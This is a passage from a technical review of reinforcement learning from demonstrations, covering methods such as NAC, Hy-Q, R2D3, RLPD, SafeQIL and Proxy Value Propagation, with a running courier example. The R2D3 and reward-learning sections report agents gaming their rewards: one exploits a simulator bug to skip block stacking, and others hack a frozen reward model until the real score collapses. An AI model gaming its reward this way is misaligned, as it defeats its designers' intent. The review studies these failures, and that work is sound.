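The policy π is the softmax of Q/α. Ordinary soft Q-learning moves the value of the recorded action a towards a target y = r + γV(s′) and, in a table, leaves the other actions alone. NAC's update also subtracts the gradient of V(s). The slope of V(s) with respect to Q(s, b) is π(b), so each action b in that state moves in proportion to

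[ 1(b = a) − π(b) ] [ y − Q(s, a) ]

The first bracket is the softmax correction and the second is the TD error. The rewards therefore determine both the direction and the size of the update. At the courier's junction, the ring road, bridge and lane again have values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, with α = 1. If she takes the ring road and the target is 1.5, the ring road's value changes by +0.30, the bridge's by −0.18 and the lane's by −0.12. If the trip goes badly and the target is 0.5, all three signs reverse. An expert-action term would raise the ring road's value relative to the others in both cases.

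Plain Q-learning on demonstrations may raise the values of untested actions along with the value of the recorded one. NAC lowers the values of the other actions as it raises the recorded action's value, so the agent follows the demonstrations unless it has evidence to the contrary.

NAC also has a second loss, which fits V(s) to a separate target. By this reference's calculation, that loss moves the bridge by +0.24 in the first case, which more than cancels the −0.18. The paper's main formulas weight the two losses equally, but the derivation in its appendix multiplies the first by 1/α. The experiments used α = 0.1, so that factor would be 10 and the downward push would be much stronger than the upward one. How well NAC holds down the values of untested actions may therefore depend on which weighting the code uses.

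The derivation also assumes that the agent's current policy chose the actions, which is false for demonstrations. The usual correction is to reweight each transition by how likely the agent was to take the action. Gao and colleagues tried this and dropped it because it worsened performance.

### Degraded demonstrations

The simplest test was a small grid with two routes to a goal, where every demonstration followed the longer one. After training on the demonstrations, both NAC and DQfD took the longer route because they had no evidence about the other. Once they could act, NAC found the shorter route, but DQfD kept copying the demonstrations, as the worked example predicts for a permanent margin.

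The main tests of NAC used Torcs, a racing game with image input and nine possible actions. A trained agent supplied 300,000 transitions as demonstrations. NAC did better than DQfD both when learning from the demonstrations alone and after it began acting in the game. Another method trained a network to imitate the demonstrations, then used its outputs as starting Q-values. It learned well from the demonstrations, but its performance dropped sharply when Q-learning began, much as Hester and colleagues had warned.

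Gao and colleagues then corrupted the demonstrations by replacing 30%, 50% or 80% of the trained agent's actions with its lowest-valued ones while it drove. The data therefore also included the effects of these mistakes on where the car went next. At all three levels, NAC outperformed DQfD and the clone, and the clone's performance dropped the most.

They also recorded three non-expert players for three hours each, which gave about 150,000 transitions. DQfD was better at first, but NAC soon overtook it. NAC did about as well as the methods with an imitation loss when it had only 10,000 transitions from the trained agent (about 30 minutes of driving), and much better than them when it had 300,000.

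Part of NAC's advantage over DQfD during play may come from forgetting the demonstrations, as in ForgER. After pretraining, NAC trains only on its own transitions, while DQfD keeps both the demonstrations and the margin loss. Forgetting cannot explain why NAC was already ahead on Torcs before either agent acted, though those demonstrations came from a good driver.

When the reward was the square of the car's speed, DQfD's performance on the demonstrations degraded severely and NAC's did not. This may have more to do with the scale of the rewards than with mistakes. Squared speeds cover a large range, and a fixed margin gives little protection against overestimates when the values are much larger than the margin.

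### Half the data from a random player

In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested replay without an expert-action term on Montezuma's Revenge, one of the two games on which Hester and colleagues had found such replay inadequate. Their method, Hy-Q, applies the ordinary Q-learning loss to a mixture of old data and the agent's own transitions. The old data came from a trained agent that scored about 6,400 points. The game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time so that an agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of actions.

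Each learner that could play the game received 100,000 old transitions. DQfD performed well when all the transitions came from the trained agent. Its performance dropped when 20% came from a random player, and it failed when half did. Hy-Q was the only method in the comparison that performed well on the half-random data. With any of the three datasets, it needed less than a tenth as many new game steps as a strong exploration method that used no demonstrations.

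DQfD treated every old transition as an expert's, so half of its expert labels in the half-random dataset were random actions. Its designers never intended this use, but a company's log often mixes actions by good and bad operators with no record of which are which. A method that relies on rewards has a clear advantage on such data.

A second experiment removed all information from the action labels. The environment was a chain of 100 steps, and only one of the ten actions at each step kept the agent on the path to the best reward. An agent acting at random would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. One dataset contained states from the correct path, but the actions recorded there were random. Behavior cloning learned nothing useful from this dataset. CQL also failed, because its penalty had no preferred action whose value it could raise. Hy-Q solved the task with 500,000 old samples and at most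 25 million new ones, because the transitions still showed which actions led onward. Across this dataset and a second one of nearly perfect trajectories, Hy-Q needed between a fifth and a tenth as many samples in total as the best previous method needed without old data.

### R2D3: a very small share of demonstrations

Hy-Q learned from 100,000 transitions in a game that always starts the same way. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) studied tasks in which the starting layout changes every episode, so copying a recorded sequence of actions does not work. The agent also sees only what is in front of it, so it has to remember what it saw earlier.

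R2D3 adds demonstrations to a recurrent Q-network, which carries a memory from step to step. It trains on sequences of 80 steps, using the first 40 only to fill the memory, and runs 256 copies of the agent in parallel. Demonstrations and agent data have separate replay buffers. Each sequence in a batch comes from the demonstration buffer with a fixed probability, called the demo ratio. The loss is a 5-step version of the double Q-learning loss, without a margin.

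The researchers built eight tasks in a simulated 3D world with 46 actions. In most of them, the agent receives no reward until it reaches a large apple. In the Baseball task, for example, it must find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor and walk through the door that opens. Three people supplied 100 demonstrations per task.

R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the average human demonstration on four. The same agent without demonstrations earned no positive reward on any task in at least ten billion steps. An agent trained by behavioral cloning also failed on all eight, as did one that the researchers call DQfD. They describe the DQfD agent as R2D3 without the recurrent memory and mention no margin loss. Its failure shows that these tasks require memory, but it doesn't show whether a margin loss would help.

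The agent could also succeed at the two remaining tasks after some changes. In Throw Across, only 54% of the original demonstrations had succeeded. After the researchers collected 30 more demonstrations, the agent solved the task in every run. In Remember Sensor, which has the longest episodes, changes to the memory and to how long each action lasted led to occasional successes.

The demo ratio had a surprisingly strong effect. Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 agents, five for each combination of four ratios and six tasks. The smallest ratio, 1/256, worked best on four tasks, and all the ratios did about equally well on the other two. A batch has 32 sequences, so at that ratio only about one batch in eight contains a demonstration, yet the agent learned nothing without demonstrations.

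If so few demonstrations are enough, they probably don't supply most of what the agent eventually learns. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the demonstrations changed what the agent tried. In a block-pushing task, the agent without demonstrations wandered at random, while R2D3 stayed near the blocks and moved them much more often. R2D3 did this billions of steps before it began to earn rewards reliably. In Baseball, R2D3 agents were picking up the bat after half a billion steps, before any of them had scored in testing.

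The Bellman equation probably explains this. TD updates carry the reward for the apple backwards through the recorded states, so the agent comes to value holding a bat or standing near the right block. It then seeks out those situations and learns from its own attempts how to get from one to the next. No term in the loss requires it to choose the demonstrator's action.

In the Wall Sensor Stack task, the demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a wall sensor, which kept a door open. R2D3 instead exploited a bug in the simulation. By pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way, it could keep the sensor active after the block was gone. Only one of the five runs made substantial progress on this task. The agent's solution improved on the demonstrations if only getting the apple matters, but not if the designers wanted it to learn stacking, and 100 demonstrations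 of stacking did not prevent it from using the bug. Gulcehre and colleagues fixed the bug and confirmed that the agent could then learn to stack.

### RLPD: half the batch and bounded values

R2D3 made efficient use of demonstrations but needed billions of environment steps, more than a robot can practise. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) aimed for a few hundred thousand. Their method, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), is a modified version of soft actor-critic for continuous actions. It uses no pretraining or imitation loss. Each batch takes half its transitions from the prior data and half from the agent's own experience, regardless of how much of each is available.

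That alone was unreliable because, on complex tasks, extrapolation error made the Q-values diverge. CQL would lower the values of untested actions, but Ball and colleagues wanted the agent to stay free to try them. They instead used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed overall size.

Its effect on the Q-values follows from a short argument. The last layer calculates Q(s, a) by multiplying a list of features ψ(s, a) by a list of weights w. If normalisation keeps the length of ψ at no more than 1, then

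|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ(s, a)‖ ≤ ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight list. An unfamiliar action cannot produce a value beyond this limit, however strange it is. In the usual form of layer normalisation the features have a length of 16 in a layer of 256 units, so the limit is 16 times as high, but the argument is the same. Training can also enlarge w. The limit therefore prevents runaway extrapolation without guaranteeing that any particular value is right.

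Unlike a margin loss, layer normalisation does not rank the demonstrated action above the others. The bridge's value can still be too high, but it probably won't be far above the values of the recorded roads. The agent will then try the bridge and correct the estimate.

RLPD also makes 20 updates for every environment step, so that rewards in the old data spread quickly to the value estimates of earlier states. This many updates can make a Q-network fit the noise in its data, so RLPD trains ten Q-networks and calculates each target from one or two of them chosen at random, taking the lower value if there are two. In tests on a few tasks, this worked better overall than penalising large weights or randomly switching off parts of the network.

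Across 21 simulated tasks, with ten runs of each, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods. It reached the level of agents pretrained on the old data after only about 10,000 steps of its own. On six tasks where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, it succeeded almost every time, in less than a third of the steps that earlier work allowed. On opening a door with a robotic hand, its score, which rewards finishing early, was 2.5 times the previous best. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training physical robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm.

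The most relevant test for expert labels used only the human demonstrations of the three hand tasks, which were 22 of the original 500 trajectories. RLPD still beat earlier methods that had the full dataset, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks. On the full dataset, removing layer normalisation made results much less consistent on two tasks and slightly improved the average on the third.

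Equal sampling also helped. The alternative is to put the old data in the agent's replay buffer at the start and sample from the whole buffer at random. With the human demonstrations, this made learning slower on the pen-turning task and less stable on the door-opening task. With a large store of mediocre walking data, it helped at first but later hindered the agent, probably because each batch contained too few of the agent's own transitions.

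Other shares worked nearly as well as one half. A quarter was slightly better in the long run on one walking task, but it made learning slower and less consistent where rewards were rare. Training only on old data did not work, so RLPD needs new experience to correct its value estimates.

RLPD still needs some tuning. Ball and colleagues chose three settings separately for each family of tasks, including whether to take the lower of two Q-values. Taking the lower value is a common protection against overestimation, but it hurt performance in the largest maze and on a simulated humanoid. Ball and colleagues also point out that agents can learn the 12 walking and running tasks quickly without old data, so those tasks are a weak test of how useful the data is.

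### Why the best share differs so much

R2D3 did best when demonstrations made up 1/256 of the replayed data, and RLPD did best when old data made up about half. The amount of experience each agent collected itself may explain much of the difference. R2D3 trained on billions of its own steps, and its 100 demonstrations covered few of the possible layouts. Replaying them often would fit the network to details of particular rooms, a kind of overfitting that Gulcehre and colleagues suspect. RLPD had little experience of its own, especially early on, so the old data were a large part of what it could train on. Layer normalisation and ten networks may also have let it replay the same transitions more often without harm. None of these studies varied the factors one at a time, so a designer with a new task would still have to test several shares.

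### Why replay alone failed in 2017

The later results don't contradict Hester and colleagues' finding that replay alone did poorly. RLPD without layer normalisation failed in the same way on 22 demonstrations, so replay alone really is inadequate in some conditions. The successful methods each added something else:

| Method | Protection against wrong values for untested actions | Demonstrations in training | Pretraining |
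| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQfD | Margin loss | Permanent, share set by priority | Yes |
| NAC | Normalising term, then practice | Pretraining only | Yes |
| R2D3 | Practice by 256 parallel agents | Permanent, best at 1/256 | No |
| RLPD | Layer normalisation, ten networks, practice | Permanent, half of each batch | No |

These methods differ most in how much they explore. DQfD played one game at a time and acted at random about 1% of the time, so it corrected its overestimates slowly. R2D3 had 256 agents, some of which acted at random much more often. Pohlen and colleagues found that removing the margin loss from Ape-X DQfD, which had 128 agents, did not significantly reduce its performance. This is consistent with the margin loss mattering less when there is more exploration.

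Hester and colleagues used demonstrations from human players, while Hy-Q's expert data on Montezuma's Revenge came from another trained agent. The agent's data are probably easier to learn from, so Hy-Q's success on that game does not prove that it would have succeeded with the 2017 human demonstrations.

Discrete actions don't always require a margin. RLPD's network takes a continuous action as an input, so what it learns about one movement carries over to similar movements. A DQN-style network has a separate output for each action, which makes a margin more useful during pretraining. But R2D3 was trained with 46 discrete actions and no margin, so practice in the environment can make up for not having one.

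An expert-action term is therefore most useful before the agent can interact with the environment. On Torcs, only NAC and DQfD performed relatively well from the start of interaction, and both keep the values of untested actions low during pretraining. RLPD has no pretraining and learns from scratch. Ten thousand poor steps do little harm in a simulator, but they may be unacceptable in a vehicle with passengers.

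### Recent comparisons with an imitation term

*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) reports how imitation losses behave when demonstrations are incomplete. People controlled a simulated robot in virtual reality, and one set of their demonstrations never reached the goal. The researchers retrained the same pretrained soft actor-critic agent in several ways, six times each. With the incomplete set, an agent with a cloning loss succeeded in 16.7% of evaluations. Adding a Q-filter, meant to ignore bad demonstrations, reduced this to 0%. Two versions of the proposed method, DA-SACBC, reached 100% and 83.3%.

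The imitation losses also destabilised the values. In 10 of the 12 runs with such a loss, the error of the Q-network rose above 40 million. The weight on random behaviour, which the algorithm adjusts automatically, rose from about 0.04 to between 43 and 444, whereas it stayed below 0.14 in every DA-SACBC run. With incomplete demonstrations, the two agents with an imitation loss averaged 1,303 and 1,375 contact episodes during retraining, more than the 422 for an agent that had no demonstrations. Even with complete demonstrations, they had 425 and 514, no better than having none, while DA-SACBC had between 124 and 134.

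Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025) take R2D3's lesson about exploration further in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*. They argue that an imitation objective can lower final performance because imitating the expert isn't the same as maximising reward. Their method, Data-Guided Noise, uses demonstrations only to shape the random noise the agent adds to its actions. This makes the agent more likely to try the expert's actions, but no term forces it to keep taking them. On seven simulated control tasks, the method improved on earlier methods of learning from prior data by a factor of up to two or three.

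Both comparisons concern imitation losses for continuous control, which mostly train the policy. Neither tests a margin or softmax term on Q-values, so their support for leaving out the expert's label is only by analogy.

### How many steps demonstrations can save

The experiments measure savings on particular tasks, while *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a general rate for a method that does keep an imitation term. The agent first clones the expert from N demonstrations. It then learns by acting, and maximises its reward minus a penalty, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and the clone's, summed over an episode. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

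The proof combines two rates. The bound on the clone's distance from the expert shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so with more demonstrations the agent can safely use a larger λ. A larger λ also makes the learning problem easier, because the agent has less reason to explore far from the clone. The number of episodes needed to solve the penalised problem to within an error ε falls in proportion to 1/(λε). If λ grows in proportion to Nε, the total number of episodes is of the order

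H⁶S³A² / (Nε²)

for a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, leaving out constants and logarithms. Twice as many demonstrations halve the number of episodes in the bound. Halving the permitted error multiplies it by four, as it does without demonstrations.

The formula describes how savings grow, but it is far too loose to predict a number of steps. With 100 demonstrations and an error of 0.1, it gives 62.5 million episodes for a tiny task with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode.

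It also requires a good expert. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the proof assumes that the expert's own policy loses no more than ε/2 compared with the best one. The general bound on the agent's loss is

(expert's loss) + (learning error) + λ × (clone's distance from the expert)

so more demonstrations from a mediocre expert do not remove the first term.

Hy-Q's guarantee makes a weaker assumption about the data. They may include any amount of bad behaviour, provided that they also cover the situations a good policy would meet. The number of samples Hy-Q needs can grow with the square of a coefficient that measures how poor this coverage is. The proof does not show that each additional demonstration saves a fixed share of the agent's own steps. Song, Zhou and colleagues instead claim a computational advantage, that a simple algorithm using both old data and practice can solve problems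 for which no efficient method is known using either alone. They also cite an earlier result that old data give no statistical advantage in tabular problems. The 1/N rate rests on a different assumption about where the data come from, since it needs them to come from a near-optimal expert.

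## When the reward leaves out what the expert cares about

NAC, Hy-Q, R2D3 and RLPD rely on rewards to separate good demonstrated actions from bad ones. That works only if the reward measures everything the expert was trying to do. Otherwise, an agent that follows the reward can override the expert. Researchers have studied this problem with a reward estimated from people's judgements, and with a reward that is correct but omits the expert's safety rules.

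### DQfD with an estimated reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained DQfD on nine games without giving it the score. The agent had Hester and colleagues' demonstrations, plus judgements about which of two short clips of play was better. A second network, the reward model, turned these judgements into an estimated reward for each screen image. Training went as follows:

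1. The agent pretrains on the demonstrations. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the margin loss is the only useful signal.
2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. The reward model trains on these comparisons, and the agent pretrains again with the estimated rewards.
4. The agent plays 100,000 steps, the annotator compares some new clips, and the reward model trains on them too. This step repeats 500 times.

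The full schedule has 6,800 comparisons, which cover less than 1% of what the agent experiences.

The reward model assumes that the annotator prefers the first clip with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total estimated rewards of the two clips. This is the Boltzmann expert model applied to clips instead of actions, and a comparison, like an action label, has no magnitude. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as comparing 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only if other comparisons happen to include rewards in between.

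Since the scale is arbitrary, they rescaled the estimated rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05. They set the margin to 1, 20 times that standard deviation, so in demonstrated states the labels probably outweigh most differences in estimated reward.

That is useful while the reward model is poor. Its estimates keep changing, and the agent recalculates the reward of every stored transition it draws, so the TD targets change too. The margin loss depends only on the expert's labels, so it keeps the estimated values of her actions above those of the alternatives, even after the reward model has improved enough to show that another action is better.

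Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro, a racing game in which the agent easily outplays the demonstrator, and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Removing the margin loss had made no significant difference in Ape-X DQfD, but that agent learned from the real score.

### Results by game

In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. These runs test how well comparisons can convey a known reward, not whether people can convey what they want. The table compares the demonstrations with DQfD trained on the learned reward and on the real one:

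| Game | Average demonstration | DQfD, learned reward | DQfD, real reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q-bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

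The imitation baseline learned from the demonstrations alone, without any reinforcement learning. Ibarz and colleagues write in their discussion of the results that demonstrations plus comparisons beat this baseline in every game except Private Eye, but in their abstract they report only seven of the nine games. In six games, the combination did better even with the smallest number of comparisons, about 1,100. In Private Eye, the comparisons made performance much worse.

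The researchers fixed this by adding automatic labels. They paired clips of the agent's early play with random clips from the demonstrations and marked the demonstration as better. The learned-reward scores in the table include these labels, which helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They hurt in Breakout, where the human player never used the high-scoring trick of sending the ball behind the wall, and the reward model learned that weakness. Unlike a margin loss, a reward model that favours the expert's style of play can affect the agent in any state it reaches.

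Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Q-bert, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons outperformed one with no demonstrations and six times as many comparisons. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro and made no significant difference in most of the remaining games.

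The worst result relative to the real reward was in Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its air runs out. The agent never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the ends of games from it and substituted a small penalty, and the extra time to shoot enemies outweighed that penalty.

Human annotators did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, which the game score doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. These are failures by the game score, but an annotator who dislikes seeing the character die may want something that the score leaves out. Annotators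 also made random errors, mislabelling between 5% and 10% of pairs, which contributed to the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in most other games.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Ibarz and colleagues tested for it by freezing the reward model from their most successful run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. This gave no significant improvement in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their real score fell sharply while their estimated reward rose.

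More experience can correct an overestimated Q-value but not an error in a frozen reward model, which gives the same wrong reward every time.

If an annotator keeps labelling clips during training, they can correct a reward model that the agent has begun to exploit. The annotator sees clips of the exploit and marks them as worse, and the reward model learns to stop rewarding them. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, though scores also dipped temporarily during normal training, especially when the labels were noisy. This correction works only if the annotator can recognise the exploit in a clip of less than two seconds.

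The three games with the worst hacking are also among those where demonstrations help most. As with the Road Runner exploit, a margin loss would offer little protection outside the recorded states, and its effect may not carry over even to nearly identical states. The researchers accidentally blanked out the score display slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agent's own images, and the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depend on demonstrations.

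### A cap from the nearest demonstrated state

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses those unrecorded states. The agent sees the task reward, but not the constraints the expert also obeys (rules about what must not happen) or the penalties for breaking them. The paper's method, SafeQIL, lowers Q-values in states that don't resemble the expert's, without trying to work out what the constraints are.

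SafeQIL builds on soft actor-critic. An additional network, the discriminator, estimates the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations. For each state s that the agent has visited, SafeQIL also looks up the most similar demonstrated state. If the expert earned r\* there, moved to s\*′ and then took a\*′, the cap for s is

cap = r\* + γQ(s\*′, a\*′)

which is an estimate of what the expert's action was worth. The loss on the agent's own transition is then

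(1 − φ) max(Q − cap, 0)² + (1 − φ)(Q − y_safe)² + φ(Q − y_task)²

The target y_task is the usual TD target. The target y_safe replaces the task reward with the penalty log φ, which is near zero in familiar states and strongly negative in unfamiliar ones. Another TD loss trains the values of the demonstrated actions on their real rewards.

Similarity here is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. The printed formula selects the state least similar to s, but the text describes the closest state, so the formula presumably contains an error.

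Suppose the program drives the van past the school, on a street the courier never uses. The discriminator gives φ = 0.2. Driving the street earns nothing, but the program expects 4 discounted points afterwards. The most similar demonstrated state has a value of 1.0, which sets the cap. The task target is 4, and the safety target is 4 + log 0.2, or about 2.39. If we ignore soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions, the value settles at 2.71 without the cap and at 1.95 with it. The cap therefore lowers the value but does not strictly limit it, since 1.95 is still almost twice the cap.

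The cap is the counterpart of Cal-QL's floor. Unlike CQL's penalty, the cap applies to every action in an unfamiliar state, so it can influence a van that approaches the school by a street with no expert labels.

### Safety against reward

The tests used four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of environments that count safety violations. A person controlled the robot by keyboard and recorded 40 demonstrations per task without any violations. Each entry below gives the average reward and then the average safety cost, over three training runs:

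| Task | SAC | SAC-GAIL | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach goals among obstacles | 27.5 / 49 | 7.2 / 45 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 11.9 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | 0.1 / 98 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5 / 245 | 0.8 / 88 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

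SAC optimizes the task reward and doesn't use the demonstrations. SAC-GAIL imitates the expert, using a discriminator's output as its only reward. VICRL infers an explicit constraint from the demonstrations and then learns a policy that satisfies it. A related method, ICRL, had higher costs than SafeQIL on every task.

SafeQIL's safety cost was 30% lower than SAC's on the first task and 76% to 93% lower on the others. However, its reward on the first task was also four fifths lower, and on the last two tasks its reward was negative, so it largely failed at them. VICRL balanced reward and safety better on the circling task, as did SAC-GAIL on box pushing. The human had no violations, which no method came near, and also earned more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks. The failure is clearest on box pushing, where the human behaved safely and earned five times as much reward as SAC, which ignored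 safety. None of the learners found that behaviour.

The cap contributed less than the method's description suggests. On the first task, removing it lowered the average cost from 34 to 29 but raised the standard deviation across runs from 3 to 14. Removing the safety-target term raised the average cost to 45, the highest of any version tested. This fits the worked example, in which the penalty lowers the value from 4 to 2.71 before the cap has any effect.

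More demonstrations did not reliably help either. With 320 demonstrations instead of 40, SafeQIL's cost rose from 34 to 44 on the first task and from 57 to 77 on box pushing. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed over several days of recording, so that similar states came with conflicting actions and caps. However, 160 demonstrations doubled the reward on the first task at the same average cost.

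The discriminator measures whether a state looks like those the expert visits, not whether it is dangerous. If the courier avoids the bridge only because she thinks it is still closed, SafeQIL will treat the bridge as probably unsafe. SafeQIL is less likely to override the expert's choices, but more likely to copy them even when they are based on a mistake.

### One label, two explanations

Suppose again that the courier takes the ring road, worth 1.0, although the bridge is worth 1.2. She may believe the bridge is closed. Or she may know it is open but refuse to pass the school, as if crossing the bridge carried a penalty of more than 0.2 that the reward leaves out.

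Both explanations predict "ring road" with certainty, so the label doesn't change the odds between them. A hundred more identical labels would rule out a careless slip but still leave those odds unchanged, because a fixed false belief produces the same labels as a fixed rule.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers a third possibility, in which experts are competent but their controls prevent them from moving efficiently. If the courier's van is too heavy for the bridge, she is right to avoid it, but a program driving a lighter van should still depart from her route.

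Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a courier who wanted to endanger the children but always did the opposite of what she wanted would also take the ring road.

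Observing the courier in more environments doesn't solve this, because the same odd planner could explain her behaviour there too. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest pairs of planner and reward include absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed rules, and that the fully reversed courier is about as simple as the sensible one. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observation alone.

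### Evidence that separates them

The result rules out learning without assumptions, but modest ones go a long way. Suppose the courier acts sensibly on what she believes, and her only possible error is about the bridge. Further evidence can then distinguish the two explanations:

| Further evidence | If she thinks the bridge is closed | If she avoids the school |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She learns that the bridge is open | Takes the bridge | Takes the ring road |
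| She drives on a Sunday, with the school shut | Takes the ring road | Takes the bridge |
| She has a more urgent parcel | Takes the ring road | Takes the ring road, if her rule is absolute |
| She compares clips of both drives | Prefers the bridge | Prefers the ring road |

The urgent parcel doesn't help, although it means she gives up more by making her choice. The clips are the kind of evidence Ibarz and colleagues collected, and they work only if they show the school.

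We can also tell the explanations apart if we know a limit on the expert's errors. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the program is given the task's costs and a model of how the system moves. If the expert takes the lowest-cost route the rules allow, every lower-cost route must break a rule somewhere. Their method generates these lower-cost routes and looks for a set of forbidden places that includes at least one place on each of them and none on the expert's route.

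They also allow for an expert whose cost is up to a fraction δ above that of the best permitted choice. If the ring road takes 12 minutes and δ is 0.1, the best permitted route takes at least 12/1.1, or about 10.9 minutes. A 10-minute route over the bridge must therefore break a rule, while an 11-minute route might be one she overlooked. The inference fails if her error is larger than δ, which could happen if she never heard that the bridge had reopened.

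Demonstrations of different tasks narrow the possibilities further. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that a constraint learned from one task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. If the courier crosses the bridge on another delivery, the program can rule out a ban on the bridge itself. But their condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, so a task with 10 states and 2 actions would need 20 policies. The constraint must also have reduced the expert's reward in each one.

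Kim, Swamy and colleagues therefore aim for a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and is almost as safe, without necessarily recovering the true constraint. Their guarantee holds even if the expert is suboptimal, as long as the true constraint is among the candidates. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts this multi-task approach for robot safety.

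The newest method, from *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), again assumes a near-perfect expert. It learns a model of the environment from safe demonstrations, uses the model to simulate small changes to the expert's actions, and treats any change that earns more reward as probably forbidden. On five simulated robot tasks, it reduced violations by between 35% and 97% compared with an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe data.

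One of their simpler tests suggests that an imperfect expert can make the inferred constraint too strict. For a four-legged robot that must not go beyond position −3, the method put the boundary at −2.05 and so forbade a safe stretch. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fit the conditions for optimal behaviour less well, so the method apparently treated some of the expert's inefficiency as a constraint.

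If no further evidence is available, the choice depends on the probability p that the courier is avoiding real harm and the size c of that harm, in units of reward. The bridge is worth 1.2 − pc on average, so taking it is better only if pc is below 0.2. If the harm is 10, the program should take the bridge only when it is more than 98% sure that the courier is mistaken.

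## Human takeovers as value labels: Proxy Value Propagation and its successors

Instead of recording trips in advance, the courier could sit in the van while the program drives and take the wheel whenever it does something she wouldn't. Unlike a recorded trip, a takeover happens in a state that the program's own driving has reached, which she might never have got into herself. It also gives the program two actions to compare, hers and the one she stopped. If she leaves the program alone, that is weak evidence that its driving is acceptable.

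A takeover still doesn't reveal why she rejected the bridge, so it can't by itself separate a mistaken belief from an unstated rule.

### Two labels for every takeover

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, turn takeovers directly into Q-values. Their method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), keeps asking the agent for its preferred action while the person is in control. It gives the person's action a_h a target value of +1 and the agent's rejected action a_n a target value of −1. For each state under human control, the loss is

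(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

PVP doesn't use the task's reward. On every transition, whether the person or the agent was driving, it adds a TD loss with the reward left out:

( Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′) )²

Half of each training batch comes from human-controlled transitions and half from the agent's own, so the labels keep their influence as takeovers become rarer.

Suppose the program drives from the depot to a crossroads, and from there to the junction, with γ = 0.9. At the junction the program chooses the bridge, and the courier takes over and steers onto the ring road. The labels move the ring road's value to 1 and the bridge's to −1. At the crossroads, the TD target for driving to the junction is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. At the depot, the target for driving to the crossroads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The TD loss also applies to the courier's own driving, but her next action is labeled +1 too,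 so the ring road's TD target is 0.9, only slightly below its label of 1.

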